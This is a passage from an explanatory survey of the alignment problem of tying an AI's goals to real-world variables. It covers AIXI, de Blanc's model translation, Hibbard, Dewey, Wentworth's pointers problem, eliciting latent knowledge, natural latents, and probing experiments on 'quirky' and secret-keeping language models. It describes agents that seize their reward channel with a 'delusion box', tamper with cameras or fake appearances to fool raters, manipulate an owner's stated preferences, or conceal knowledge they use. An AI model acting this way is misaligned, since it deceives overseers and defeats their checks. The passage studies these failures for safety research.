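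The rules were least precise on a set of tasks that ask for information from the open web, where their precision was 25% and the GPT-4o judge's was 77.8%. Rules are better suited to goals that leave a definite record. They also lack the judge's main advantage, which is that it accepts any goal in words, because somebody has to write a rule for each goal.

A check by execution comes after the action, unless the agent has an exact simulator such as the Diplomacy program. An agent can click a filter and go back if the results are wrong, but it can't place an order just to find out whether the kettle will arrive by Friday. For that step, it still has to rely on the forecast and the judge.

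## What happens to a goal when the predictor's variables are learned or replaced?

An evaluator that works with one predictor can fail when engineers retrain that predictor, because the new version may use different variables. Suppose the household robot's predictor describes a cup by two learned numbers, φ₁, which tracks the cup's height, and φ₂, which tracks its distance from the sink. The owner wants the cup as high as possible, so the objective is 1 × φ₁ + 0 × φ₂. After retraining, the forecasts are more accurate, but φ₁ now tracks distance from the sink and φ₂ tracks height. With the old weights, the robot carries the cup away from the sink. The evaluator still receives two numbers and returns a score, so no error message appears.

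The repair is easy if somebody knows how the old variables depend on the new ones. If φ = Mφ′ for a known matrix M, then

> w·φ = w·(Mφ′) = (Mᵀw)·φ′,

so the weights Mᵀw express the old goal in the new variables. Here M swaps the two numbers, and the weights become 0 and 1. Redefining an objective in this way so that it applies to a new set of variables is called rebinding. It needs a function from the new variables to the old ones, which is hard to find when a model has learned its variables and nobody has a list of what they mean.

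### AIXI and its sense data

In AIXI, a theoretical agent defined by Marcus Hutter, nobody chooses the variables at all. AIXI treats every computer program as a hypothesis about how its actions lead to its inputs, which include a reward. It discards the programs that got past inputs wrong and weights the rest by length, so a program that is one bit longer counts half as much. If only the next reward mattered, its choice would be

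> a* = argmax over a of Σ 2^(−|q|) r(q, a),

where the sum runs over the remaining programs q, |q| is a program's length in bits, and r(q, a) is the reward it predicts after action a. No computer can run AIXI. A finite variant called AIXI-tl considers only programs that are shorter than l bits and finish within time t.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, explains why a goal about something in the outside world, such as the number of diamonds, has no identifiable variables to refer to when an agent can use any program to predict its inputs. People can interpret the program's outputs because these have to match the bits that arrive from, say, a webcam. The rest of the program can be anything that produces those bits. Even if it models every atom in the room, no general rule finds the diamonds in that model. A program might even predict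 the webcam by simulating a universe in which a superintelligent civilization evolves and works out the next bit. Counting real diamonds would then require decoding that civilization's thoughts.

AIXI can therefore maximize only functions of its inputs. If its designers reward it for pictures of diamonds, it may build a machine that takes over the webcam and shows it such pictures. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, describes Ring and Orseau's formal version of this problem, in which the agent can use a "delusion box" to rewrite its own observations. Let p be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let r be the average reward it can earn without the box, where the maximum is 1. Using the box is worth at least p, and not using it is worth at most rp + (1 − p), so using the box is better whenever p exceeds 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.8, that threshold is about 83%, and the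 agent can raise p by exploring. Hibbard notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments are not complete proofs. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) likewise concludes that AIXI "cannot be made to solve arbitrary tasks", because it eventually takes control of its own reward.

This limitation led Armstrong to correct his paper on orthogonality. In an online draft, he called AIXI the best possible agent among "utility function maximisers" and wrote that it works for any utility function plugged into it. A commenter objected that AIXI can maximize a reward channel or another function of its sense data, but not a function of its environment. The commenter credited the researcher Daniel Dewey with showing that this problem is hard to fix.

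In the published version, Armstrong ranks AIXI first among "reward signal maximisers" instead. He adds another theoretical agent, a supercomputer outside the universe that knows the laws of physics fairly well. It computes the future and advises an agent inside. The variables of this predictor are known, but someone still has to define a clean cup in terms of physics. His oracle argument doesn't depend on AIXI, because the oracle answers questions in human vocabulary.

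*Save the princess* proposes giving AIXI a utility function over the state of its environment. One reply accepts that this works if the environment really is a program of the kind AIXI considers, running separately from the AI. But if the environment is at least as complex as the AI, no program in AIXI's mixture simulates the environment's true state. AIXI would still predict better than any computable predictor, but none of the states it scored would be the environment's true state.

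### The diamond maximizer

Arbital's example is an agent that should turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The example uses diamond because the goal seems easy to define: the agent only has to count the carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. The agent also has unlimited computing power, so that only the problem of defining the goal remains.

Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. They restrict AIXI-tl to hypotheses in which the universe consists of classical atoms, and they fix a rule that translates each simulated universe into webcam data. In their format, a carbon atom is an object of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms it is bound to. The utility function counts the type-6 objects whose list contains exactly four other type-6 objects. The goal is now expressed in variables that every hypothesis contains, so the function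 can score any future the agent considers.

But real atoms have nuclei, and experiments eventually produce data that no simple universe of classical atoms can explain. The agent can't switch to nuclear physics, because its designers excluded all such hypotheses. The simplest hypothesis left is a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer, which simulates nuclear and quantum physics and controls the webcam. The agent then tries to increase the number of diamonds in the universe outside that computer. Arbital says it isn't obvious what the agent would do.

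Allowing nuclear hypotheses doesn't help if the utility function stays the same. In this invented example, the agent can run a diamond press or leave it off:

| Hypothesis | Probability | Diamonds counted, press on | Diamonds counted, press off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear physics is true | 0.999 | 0 | 0 |
| A computer made of classical atoms simulates nuclear physics | 0.001 | 40 | 41 |
| Weighted average | | 0.040 | 0.041 |

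If nuclear physics is true, the press makes a thousand diamonds, but their atoms are clusters of protons, neutrons and electrons, so the function finds no type-6 objects and returns 0 for both plans. The agent's choice then depends only on the unlikely hypothesis, and the agent leaves the press off. An agent that gave nuclear physics no probability would do the same, because a hypothesis that gives every plan the same score can't affect the ranking.

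A person in the agent's position would probably decide that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and go on making diamonds. This is rebinding again, and the same condition for expressing a goal over new variables applies. The goal carries over if the nuclear description determines which atoms are carbon and how they are bound, because the old utility function can then be applied to those results. But somebody or something has to supply the definition of carbon, and according to Arbital's article, nobody has a candidate formula for finding such definitions automatically.

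### Unknown substrate and unknown representation

Arbital separates two reasons why a hand-written utility function might fail to find diamonds. With an unknown substrate, people don't know what diamonds are ultimately made of. They might define carbon by its protons and protons by their quarks, and then discover that something else underlies quarks. With an unknown representation, people know exactly what a diamond is but not which parts of the agent's model stand for it.

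The retrained robot has an unknown representation. The engineers don't know which learned number tracks height, even though the owner knows what height is and physics hasn't changed. According to Arbital, this kind of problem is likely to arise long before an AI discovers new physics, because an agent is likely to find a more efficient way to represent diamonds well before it learns that they're made of something unexpected.

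A practical agent would also use several levels of description at once. It might represent an aeroplane by its wings when calculating lift and by its atoms when studying corrosion. A goal about diamonds would have to apply at every level and give consistent answers, even where the agent never works out the atomic details. Arbital reports no formal proposal for reasoning with models that combine levels in this way, even with unlimited computing power.

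### De Blanc's translation between models

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) proposed an automatic procedure for rebinding goals, long before the planners with learned codes described earlier and at a much smaller scale. He wanted goals to concern the environment itself, because a reward signal is only a proxy for it.

His models have a finite number of hidden states. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The agent has a utility function U₀ for the states of the old model and needs one for the states of the new model. De Blanc looks for a matrix φ that translates each new state s′ into probabilities of old states s. The new utility is then

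> U₁(s′) = Σ φ(s, s′) U₀(s), summed over the old states s.

To find φ, he also introduces a matrix ψ that translates old states into new ones. (He writes it φ⁻¹, although it need not be an exact inverse.) The two models should then be able to simulate each other. For example, the agent can start from a new state, translate it with φ, predict the effect of an action in the old model and translate the result back with ψ. That should give nearly the same answer as the new model. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings. So the procedure minimizes

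> Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence summed over the columns. D is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as the second becomes a worse approximation of the first.

De Blanc tested this on an agent in a corridor. In the old model, the corridor has four squares, and the agent wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. The search for φ and ψ started from random values and could get stuck on poor solutions, so de Blanc ran it ten times and kept the best result. The last column of this table adds a goal he didn't test, which is to stand on the old third square.

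| New square | Translation into old squares | Utility for "right end" | Utility for "third square" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Under this translation, the agent still goes to the right end, as most people would expect, even though the translation predicts poorly in the middle of the corridor. For example, moving right from new square 3 takes the agent to square 4, but translating into the old model and back gives square 4 a probability of only 0.36 and square 5 a probability of 0.50.

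With the other goal, the agent would go to square 4. The old third square was both third from the left and second from the right, and the translation keeps only its position from the right. That would be wrong if the programmer chose the third square because a power socket is three squares from the left end. De Blanc's criterion can't take the programmer's reason into account, because it compares only the two models' transitions and sensor readings.

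A translation can reverse a goal. Suppose a sealed box contains a coin, and the agent can turn the box over, which also turns the coin over. No sensor reading depends on the coin. A translation that swaps heads and tails would turn the goal of having the coin heads up into the goal of having it tails up. It fits the two models exactly as well as the correct translation does, so the criterion can't distinguish between them.

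De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models. A model with 20 yes-or-no variables has about a million states, so φ alone would have about a trillion entries. He leaves open how to handle continuous models, time steps of different lengths, and new sensors and motors. The last problem matters for a household robot because a new camera changes the readings that the criterion uses to match the two models.

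### Specifications matched to a learned model

Hibbard proposes an alternative to translating an old utility function, in which an agent first learns a model of its environment and then computes utility from that model's variables. Because the designer can't know those variables in advance, the utility function starts as a specification, such as a description or an image, and a matching program searches the model for the part that fits it.

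Hibbard replaces AIXI's mixture of programs with the single most probable model, q. The utility of a history h of actions and observations is

> u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z), summed over the possible histories z of the model's internal states.

This has the same form as the planning rule, with an average over things the agent can't observe directly. The model is a network of variables with explicit rules for how each one changes, so a matching program can search it.

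In his main example, the environment has three yes-or-no variables, s, r and v. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The new value of s is "yes" if exactly one of the previous r and v was "yes", but 1% of the time this result is flipped. The agent sees s and v but not r, and it can use a delusion box to replace what it sees with values it chooses.

The specification gives the agent 1 point when its action matches "the environment variable that is not observed" and 0 otherwise. During training, the agent watches s and v go through a cycle of seven combinations, which two yes-or-no variables can't explain. The shortest model that fits has a third variable, and the quoted description refers to that variable.

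The agent now has a reason not to use the delusion box. While it watches s, it knows the next value of r and can score a point every time. If it blocks its view, the occasional reversals of s make its guesses about r less and less accurate, until it scores about half the time. An agent that maximized a function of its observations would have no such reason to avoid the box. Hibbard gives examples of this behaviour but no general proof. He points out that an agent with an accurate model would gain nothing by continuing to look if its environment had no chance events.

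Under this proposal, designers must know something about the environment to write a specification. Even a sensible specification may match no variable or several, in which case the agent fails or keeps learning until it finds a match. If a later model explained the same cycle with two unobserved variables, "the variable that is not observed" would be ambiguous. Hibbard assumes that a suitable matching program exists but doesn't describe one for realistic models. In his example, a utility function is 1 when "John Smith is healthy", so the program would have to find both the person and his health.

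Arbital suggests a similar search for diamonds, in which the program would look for objects with six small parts of one kind and six of another, bound to four similar objects in a tetrahedral arrangement. The engineer can rerun the search whenever the model changes, without knowing in advance which category holds the diamonds. If the program finds several candidates, Arbital recommends asking the programmers which one they meant rather than optimizing an average of them.

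### Learning which utility function to use

Hibbard's designer knows the goal and lacks only the variables. In *Learning What to Value*, published in 2011, Dewey proposed an agent that is also uncertain about the goal. It has a pool of possible utility functions and a rule that gives each one a probability in the light of the evidence. The score of a plan a is

> the average, over possible histories h given a, of Σ P(Uᵢ | h) Uᵢ(h), summed over the pool.

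Suppose the pool contains two goals for the household robot, "the cup is clean" with probability 0.8 and "the cup looks clean" with probability 0.2. In the earlier example, washing gives a 0.9 chance of each, while turning the dirty side away gives a 0.05 chance of a clean cup and a 0.99 chance of a clean-looking one. Weighted by the goals' probabilities, washing scores 0.9 and turning scores 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.238, so the robot washes the cup. If the pool contained only "the cup looks clean", it would turn the dirty side away.

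The agent therefore needs a pool of goals that includes the right one, or one close to it, and a rule for how evidence changes each goal's probability. The agent can exploit a poor rule. Suppose the robot turns the cup and persuades its owner to say, "As long as it looks nice." If the rule then raises the probability of the second goal to 0.95, this plan scores 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.943, which is higher than the score for washing. A better rule would treat the remark as weak evidence because the robot caused it.

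Dewey's utility functions also take the history of actions and observations as input. Whether a cup is clean isn't part of that history, so each function has to infer it, and one way would be to use a learned model with a matched variable. Hibbard's and Dewey's designs could work together. Matching would find the variable for cleanliness, and evidence from people would show how much the owner values it.

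### Can whatever taught the concept teach it again?

In the comments on Arbital, Christiano objects that the difficulty comes from the diamond example itself. Diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to specify a world and then say what diamond is in that world. He thinks everyone already agrees that this would not work for real goals. The alternatives he takes seriously define the agent's behaviour in terms of its perceptions. The agent could then relearn what a "programmer" is under a new physical theory, through the same mechanism by which it first learned the concept. He thinks it more likely that the agent would not need to relearn it, because its beliefs about what the word refers to would adjust along with its beliefs about physics.

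Six months later he still considered this a serious concern, and he reported that Bostrom had independently responded the same way. He accepts that there is "some real problem" in getting agents to care about things in the world, but he finds this a strange way to describe it.

The history of chemistry supports his view. Chemists didn't lose track of carbon when physicists discovered the nucleus, because they could still identify it by the same samples and reactions. Some of Arbital's own suggestions also resemble reteaching, such as defining diamonds as the causes of labelled pictures, or having programmers inspect the model after each change.

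How well this works for a planning wrapper depends on the form in which the engineers keep the goal:

| What the engineers keep | What happens when the predictor's codes change |
|---|---|
| A goal image | The new encoder converts it into a new code, though distances to that code may rank plans differently |
| Only the old code of the goal image | The planner compares new codes with an unrelated list of numbers |
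| Weights on learned features | The weights reward the wrong things until someone refits them |
| Frames that people have scored | Engineers can fit new weights or a new classifier to the new codes |
| A formula over named quantities, such as the cup's height | It works again once someone retrains the detectors that supply those quantities |
| A sentence for a separate judge | It still works if the judge can read the new forecasts |

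Goals expressed as pictures, scored examples or sentences carry over best when the predictor changes, because none of these depends on its internal codes. This fits Christiano's view, and engineers therefore have a good reason to store the original material as well as the numbers they derived from it.

When engineers replace a language-model judge, the new model can read the same prompt without further teaching, but *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* found that it may score the same outcomes differently. This suggests that the interpretation of a goal may also change when a predictor is retrained, although the results concern judges and may not apply to predictors.

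A retrained predictor can also drop a detail the goal needs. Hara and Suzuki, for example, could read the hand position accurately only after they trained the codes to preserve it. Refitting the evaluator can't restore a detail the new codes have lost. Engineers can check for this by setting aside some labelled frames, refitting the evaluator after each retraining, and comparing its errors on those frames with the old evaluator's. They should also compare how the old and new evaluators rank the same plans, since a small average error can hide a large one on the plan the robot chooses.

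When the new variables introduce a distinction that the old examples never covered, such as the one between carbon-14 and lighter isotopes of carbon, reteaching requires someone to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. Arbital points out that if the agent is supposed to ask its programmers, its definition of a programmer may depend on the old variables too. Christiano answers that the agent can relearn that concept in the same way, which seems reasonable as long as the people who taught it are still available to supply examples.

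The examples can also teach the new evaluator the same wrong concept as the old one. If people label cups as clean by looking at camera frames, both evaluators learn to recognize cups that look clean. Retraining changes the codes but not the labels, so the robot keeps turning dirty sides away from the camera. Laboratory swabs from some of the cups would give labels that separate clean cups from ones that only look clean.

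## Can goals about things people never observe be located inside a learned model?

A laboratory swab can show whether a cup is clean, but people also care about things that nobody will ever check. Suppose we pay someone to etch our names on a plaque and send it out of the solar system on a spacecraft. We would care whether the names were there, even though we might never find out. John Wentworth, the alignment researcher who gave this example, argued in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that human values are mostly about latent variables, meaning things that people infer and don't observe directly.

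### The pointers problem

Wentworth models a person as an agent who picks the action a with the highest value of

> E[u(X) | o, a],

where o is what she has observed and X stands for the variables in her own model of the world. This looks like the planning rule, but u applies to X, and most of X consists of things like trees, cars and other people's moods. She wants other people to be happy, and it isn't enough that they look happy to her. She can also hope that someone who disappeared ten years ago is living well, without ever learning the truth.

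An AI that learns a person's goals from her judgements can miss that she cares about things she never observes. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows someone pictures from several possible worlds and asks her to rank the worlds. One world contains a genocide in a country that gets little attention, but none of the pictures reveal it, so she ranks that world as high as a peaceful one. She gives low ranks only to worlds whose pictures include news reports of mass graves, so the AI may conclude that she wants mass killings kept out of the news.

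If she ranked the AI's actions instead of pictures, she would have to foresee all their consequences using a model of the world that may be wrong. Some actions might not fit into her model at all, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have fitted into a premodern person's.

A person's choices don't reveal whether she cares about something she never observes. Suppose her utility u depends on an unobserved variable X, and let u′(o, a) = E[u(X) | o, a] be the utility she expects given her observations o and actions a. An agent that cares only about u′ makes exactly the same choices as she does. For example, suppose she drinks milk that smells fresh and throws away milk that smells sour. She may want to avoid illness and believe that sour milk causes it, or she may simply want milk that smells fresh. A robot that can detect bacteria needs to know which goal she has, because only the first gives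 it a reason to throw away contaminated milk that smells fresh.

Wentworth asks which variables in the world, or in an AI's model of it, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model. He calls this the pointers problem.

### Missing, uncomputed and undetermined variables

The variable a person cares about may have no counterpart in the AI's model. Wentworth asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts. The question seems easy if she would stop caring about them on learning that ghosts don't exist. Abram Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, makes the case harder by supposing that her ancestors' ghosts are her main reason for being honest and diligent. If she learned they didn't exist, she might keep these values, abandon them, or keep only those she thinks she would have held anyway. If she doesn't trust her first reaction,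 an AI shouldn't treat it as her final view.

Demski's other example is depression. People talk about it as a single condition behind a range of symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce each other. Suppose an AI models the separate problems and the links between them, but has no variable for depression. Its forecasts may be better than ours, but "reduce depression" doesn't refer to anything in its model. Demski warns against giving the AI the goal of convincing people that depression has been cured, or having it fall back on the cruder human model.

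Wentworth would look for a translation between the two models. Demski doubts this is quite right, because there may be no good translation, and he would want the AI to fail gracefully in that case. He suggests asking whether, according to the person's own beliefs, the AI's estimate of the variable tracks the truth. If the AI only had to agree with her estimate, it could succeed by fooling her. She might reasonably trust the AI more than herself, as she might trust a psychiatrist with a Nobel Prize for a new theory of depression. But that trust rests partly on visible results, such as better treatments, and there would be no visible results for the plaque on the spacecraft.

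The second difficulty is that the person may never have computed the variable. Wentworth thinks of a person's world model as a compact program that works out details only when she needs them. If her utility is a sum f(X₁) + f(X₂) + … over everyone alive, and her action affects only the third person, she only needs to compare values of f(X₃). She can therefore care about a stranger in Mumbai without ever having thought about him, but her choices provide no evidence about how much she cares.

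*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) argues that an AI could infer many values a person has never had a chance to show from other values the person holds. De Font-Reaulx has never had a chance to show that he doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, but anyone who knows that he values his health can infer it. In his formula, the value of an outcome is its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to other things the person values. Suppose having flu is worth −10 to someone, avoiding it is worth 0, and a vaccination lowers her risk from 20% to 5%. The vaccination is then worth −0.5 − (−2) = 1.5, even if she has never considered getting one.

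The paper presents an argument but no experiment. Its method covers only value that derives from something else. If someone values a stranger's happiness for its own sake, that happiness appears in the formula as an intrinsic value, which the AI has to learn in some other way. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what an AI should do when a value depends on a false belief, as when someone enjoys smoking because he thinks it is harmless.

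Finally, the data may not determine the variable. Even a perfect reasoner can't deduce the position of every atom in a tree from a video, or always tell whether a smile is genuine. A planner can still average over the possibilities, but the result depends on the probabilities the planner starts with. Two models can predict every observation equally well but assign different probabilities to the same hidden fact. The planner might then choose different actions with each model, and no further observations would show which model is right.

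### Replies to Wentworth

A review published alongside Wentworth's essay calls the question important but not very novel, because de Blanc had asked nearly the same thing about an agent that changes its own model. The reviewer mainly criticizes Wentworth for giving the person a fixed model, whereas real people learn. They start with many hypotheses about the world, and their values have to apply to all of them.

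The reviewer suggests defining her reward r on a coarse model that never changes. Every detailed hypothesis must then come with a map ι from its states s to the coarse states, so that her utility is r(ι(s)). This guarantees that the goal can be written in the variables of any hypothesis she considers. The coarse model leaves much of the world's behaviour open, so many hypotheses can fit it. But a predictor trained on video doesn't come with such a map, so somebody would have to find one.

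A capable language model may understand what people mean by "happy", but an evaluator's score also has to depend on the variable that represents it. Suppose an AI is rewarded whenever a customer presses a button, and she promises to press it if she gets a good kettle. The AI could understand exactly what she means by "good" and still deliver a kettle with a fault she won't notice until after she has pressed it. Its designers need a way to find the variable for a good kettle and make the objective depend on it.

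### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, using a planning wrapper as their example. An AI operates the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery, to protect a diamond from thieves. Its predictor takes a camera's recording so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. People rate some of these forecasts, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and a planner searches for the actions with the best predicted rating.

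Many of the action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. The forecast frames would be accurate and show nothing wrong. But a predictor that correctly forecasts how tampering affects the picture must presumably represent the tampering somewhere in its computation. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a system to report such facts.

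More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues favour adding them, but they don't want to rely on cameras alone because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat every camera. They also consider it dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

One proposal is to attach a reporter to the predictor, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The planner's objective could then require the answer "yes" as well as a good picture. To train the reporter, people would label cases in which they can easily tell what happened, for example because a weak AI was operating the vault. The hope is that the reporter would then answer correctly in harder cases.

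### Two reporters with the same training score

Christiano and colleagues show how this could fail by supposing that both the predictor and the person reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a network of variables with arrows showing which ones depend directly on which others. The person's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for what occupies each point in space.

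One possible reporter, the direct translator, computes the person's variables from the predictor's. It computes the diamond's position and checks whether that position is inside the vault. Another, the human simulator, uses only the actions and the video, including the predicted frames, to predict what a person would conclude from them.

| Case | Where the diamond is | A person's answer to "Is it in the vault?" | Direct translator | Human simulator |
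|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | In the vault | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Gone | No | No | No |
| A thief clumsily covers the camera and takes it | Gone | No | No | No |
| A thief makes the camera show a perfect fake picture | Gone | Yes | No | Yes |

The training data contain only cases like the first three, in which people know the answer. Both reporters answer all of these correctly, so they have the same training loss. Adding cases like the fourth would make matters worse, because people would label them "yes" and the human simulator would then have a lower training loss than the direct translator.

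If the reporter simulates a person's answers, the original problem remains, because a plan that fools the person also gets the desired answer from the reporter.

Christiano and colleagues considered a series of remedies and looked for a case where each one would fail. The table shows some of them.

| Remedy | Why it might favour the translator | How a simulator might still win |
|---|---|---|
| Let the person who operated the vault label the case | She knows about her own tricks, which an observer could miss | It checks for every trick that a person could think of |
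| Give people AI assistants that do research for them | They can label cases that no unaided person understands | The predictor may have learned facts that research can't reach with the same computing budget |
| Penalize complicated reporters | The translator doesn't need a whole model of human reasoning | Translating from a huge predictor may be more complicated than simulating a person |
| Penalize slow reporters | The translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out | Simulating a person may be quick enough on the training cases |
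| Penalize reporters that wait for the predicted video | The translator can answer as soon as the theft is settled | What people will believe is sometimes settled before the theft is |

In the last case, a thief tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. Once the tampering succeeds, a reporter can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, so it can answer "yes" before the theft.

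These counterexamples are hypothetical, and no experiment shows how often they would occur. Christiano and colleagues rejected any method with one plausible failure because they wanted something that would still work for systems far more capable than people. They thought penalizing slow reporters was more promising than most of their other ideas. They were optimistic about making significant progress by the end of 2022, either toward a solution or toward a clear understanding of why the problem is hard.

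### An impossibility theorem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned the argument about the two reporters into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They proved that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on an agent's behaviour is guaranteed to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is always correct during training.

In one example, an AI answers questions about the weather using reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers also want to ask whether the sun was shining, but they have no measurement of sunshine, so their feedback can't depend on it directly. The AI may be able to infer sunshine from the other measurements better than the developers can. An honest agent would report its best guess, while another agent would give whatever answer the developers would evaluate as correct. Training may produce either one if it doesn't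 favor some maximum-reward agents over others.

The theorem covers agents that adapt perfectly to every change in their environment, so making the agent more capable doesn't remove the problem. It also applies to systems that only answer questions, such as the Scientist AI that Bengio and colleagues proposed. The theorem rules out certainty that an agent is honest, but it doesn't establish how likely a dishonest agent is. Friedl and colleagues also show that correct feedback can give an agent an incentive to answer honestly in some circumstances. The theorem is about strategies that depend only on behaviour, so it doesn't rule out methods that examine the model's internals.

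### Natural latents

Such methods are more likely to work if different models tend to use the same variables. Wentworth had already suggested in his essay that models should share some variables. Examining one tree reveals a good deal about other trees, so even an alien with a very different model of the world would have reason to recognize the pattern.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when one model's variable must be a function of another's. Let X₁ and X₂ be two things that both models predict, and let Λ be a latent variable. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

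- **Mediation:** once we know Λ, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** either of the two is enough to determine Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

We can measure the temperature of a gas in a sealed container from any small region of the gas. Once we know the temperature, the detailed motion of the molecules in one region gives us almost no information about their motion in a distant one.

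The theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who give the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂ but may use different latent variables. It assumes that both agents' latents satisfy mediation. Alice can then be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

If Alice's latent is natural, it equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). Given the value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so Bob's latent determines Alice's. A natural latent is therefore enough. Redundancy is also necessary, because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, and Alice's latent must be a function of his in both cases.

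Exact natural latents are rare, but the results also hold approximately. Suppose someone rolls a die of unknown bias 1,000 times. The first 500 rolls and the second 500 give about the same estimate of the bias, and the two batches are independent given the bias. The bias is therefore approximately a natural latent.

Wentworth and Lorell calculate the error in a related example about a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two results nearly always agree unless the coin is close to fair. On average, knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's result, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin flip. The batches are independent once the bias is known. The theory implies that any variable with this property,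 even one that looks strange to Carol, leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the result.

For a planning wrapper, this would mean that a predictor with unfamiliar codes still contains a person's variable, provided the conditions hold. They may well hold for many physical properties. They are less likely to hold for "the guest feels welcome." What she tells her host and what she writes in the guest book both depend on how polite she is, so her feelings alone don't explain why the two agree, and neither is a reliable sign of her feelings. Her politeness is probably closer to a natural latent than her sense of welcome is.

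The approximate version has a further weakness when a planner searches for good forecasts. Suppose that when the vault's camera shows a diamond, the diamond is missing in one case in 1,000. The picture then leaves only about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about the diamond, so redundancy nearly holds for the camera. But this is an average over all those cases, and a planner that searches for good pictures may choose one where the diamond is missing every time.

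The theorem also establishes that a translation exists but doesn't provide a way to find it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. As evidence that minds converge on common concepts, they point out that babies need few examples to learn a word and that researchers find human concepts inside neural networks. This evidence is encouraging for words like "cup" and "diamond", but weaker for concepts that people apply differently from one another.

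### Reading facts that a model's answers conceal

Researchers have tested whether they can recover such facts from language models. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In addition, for example, Bob accepts an answer whose first digit is one too high, so he calls 23 + 45 = 78 true and 23 + 45 = 68 false. They used 12 sets of questions and eight base models with up to 12 billion parameters, which gave 96 quirky models.

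They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read the numbers inside a model as it processes a prompt. They used only Alice's prompts, where the correct answer and the model's own answer are the same, so a probe could learn to detect either one. The two answers differ in Bob's prompts, which makes it possible to tell which one a probe learned.

Mallen and colleagues scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. They then measured how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful behaviour a probe recovered. The best method recovered 89% on Bob's prompts. When they trained it only on Alice's easiest questions and tested it on Bob's hardest, it still recovered 75%, which corresponds to an AUROC of just under 0.8. Probes generalized better from the middle layers of the network than from layers closer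 to the output.

In the harder test, the same method recovered 92% of the gap on questions about sentiment but 40% on a set of science questions. Two methods that learn without correct answers recovered 15% and 36% of the gap when fitted to all the prompts.

Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect a model's untrustworthy answers, without trying to recover the correct ones. They recorded the normal pattern of probe outputs across layers on Alice's easy questions and flagged prompts that departed from it. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95.

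This is good evidence that a model can represent a correct answer while giving a wrong one. It is weaker evidence about the vault, because the base models had probably learned much of the relevant material before being trained on Bob's errors, and the questions were about facts that people can check. A probe trained on human labels could also find a variable for what people would believe, which fits the labels as well as the truth does whenever people are right. Bob's errors test a version of this problem, but they follow simple rules, unlike the beliefs of someone watching a sophisticated theft.

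Earlier in 2023, Roger and colleagues had studied measurement tampering, in which a measurement stops reflecting the outcome it is supposed to measure. According to Mallen and colleagues, Roger's team trained models on proxies for an outcome, then tested whether they could predict the real outcome by using probes and further training on only the cases where the proxies were accurate. Unlike the quirky models, these models weren't specifically trained on the true answers.

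*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) studies models that use a fact but deny knowing it. The researchers trained three families of these models. In one, the model replies as if it knows that the user is female, but denies knowing this when asked. Another language model, the auditor, had to guess the secret using various techniques, some of which examined the model's internal activity.

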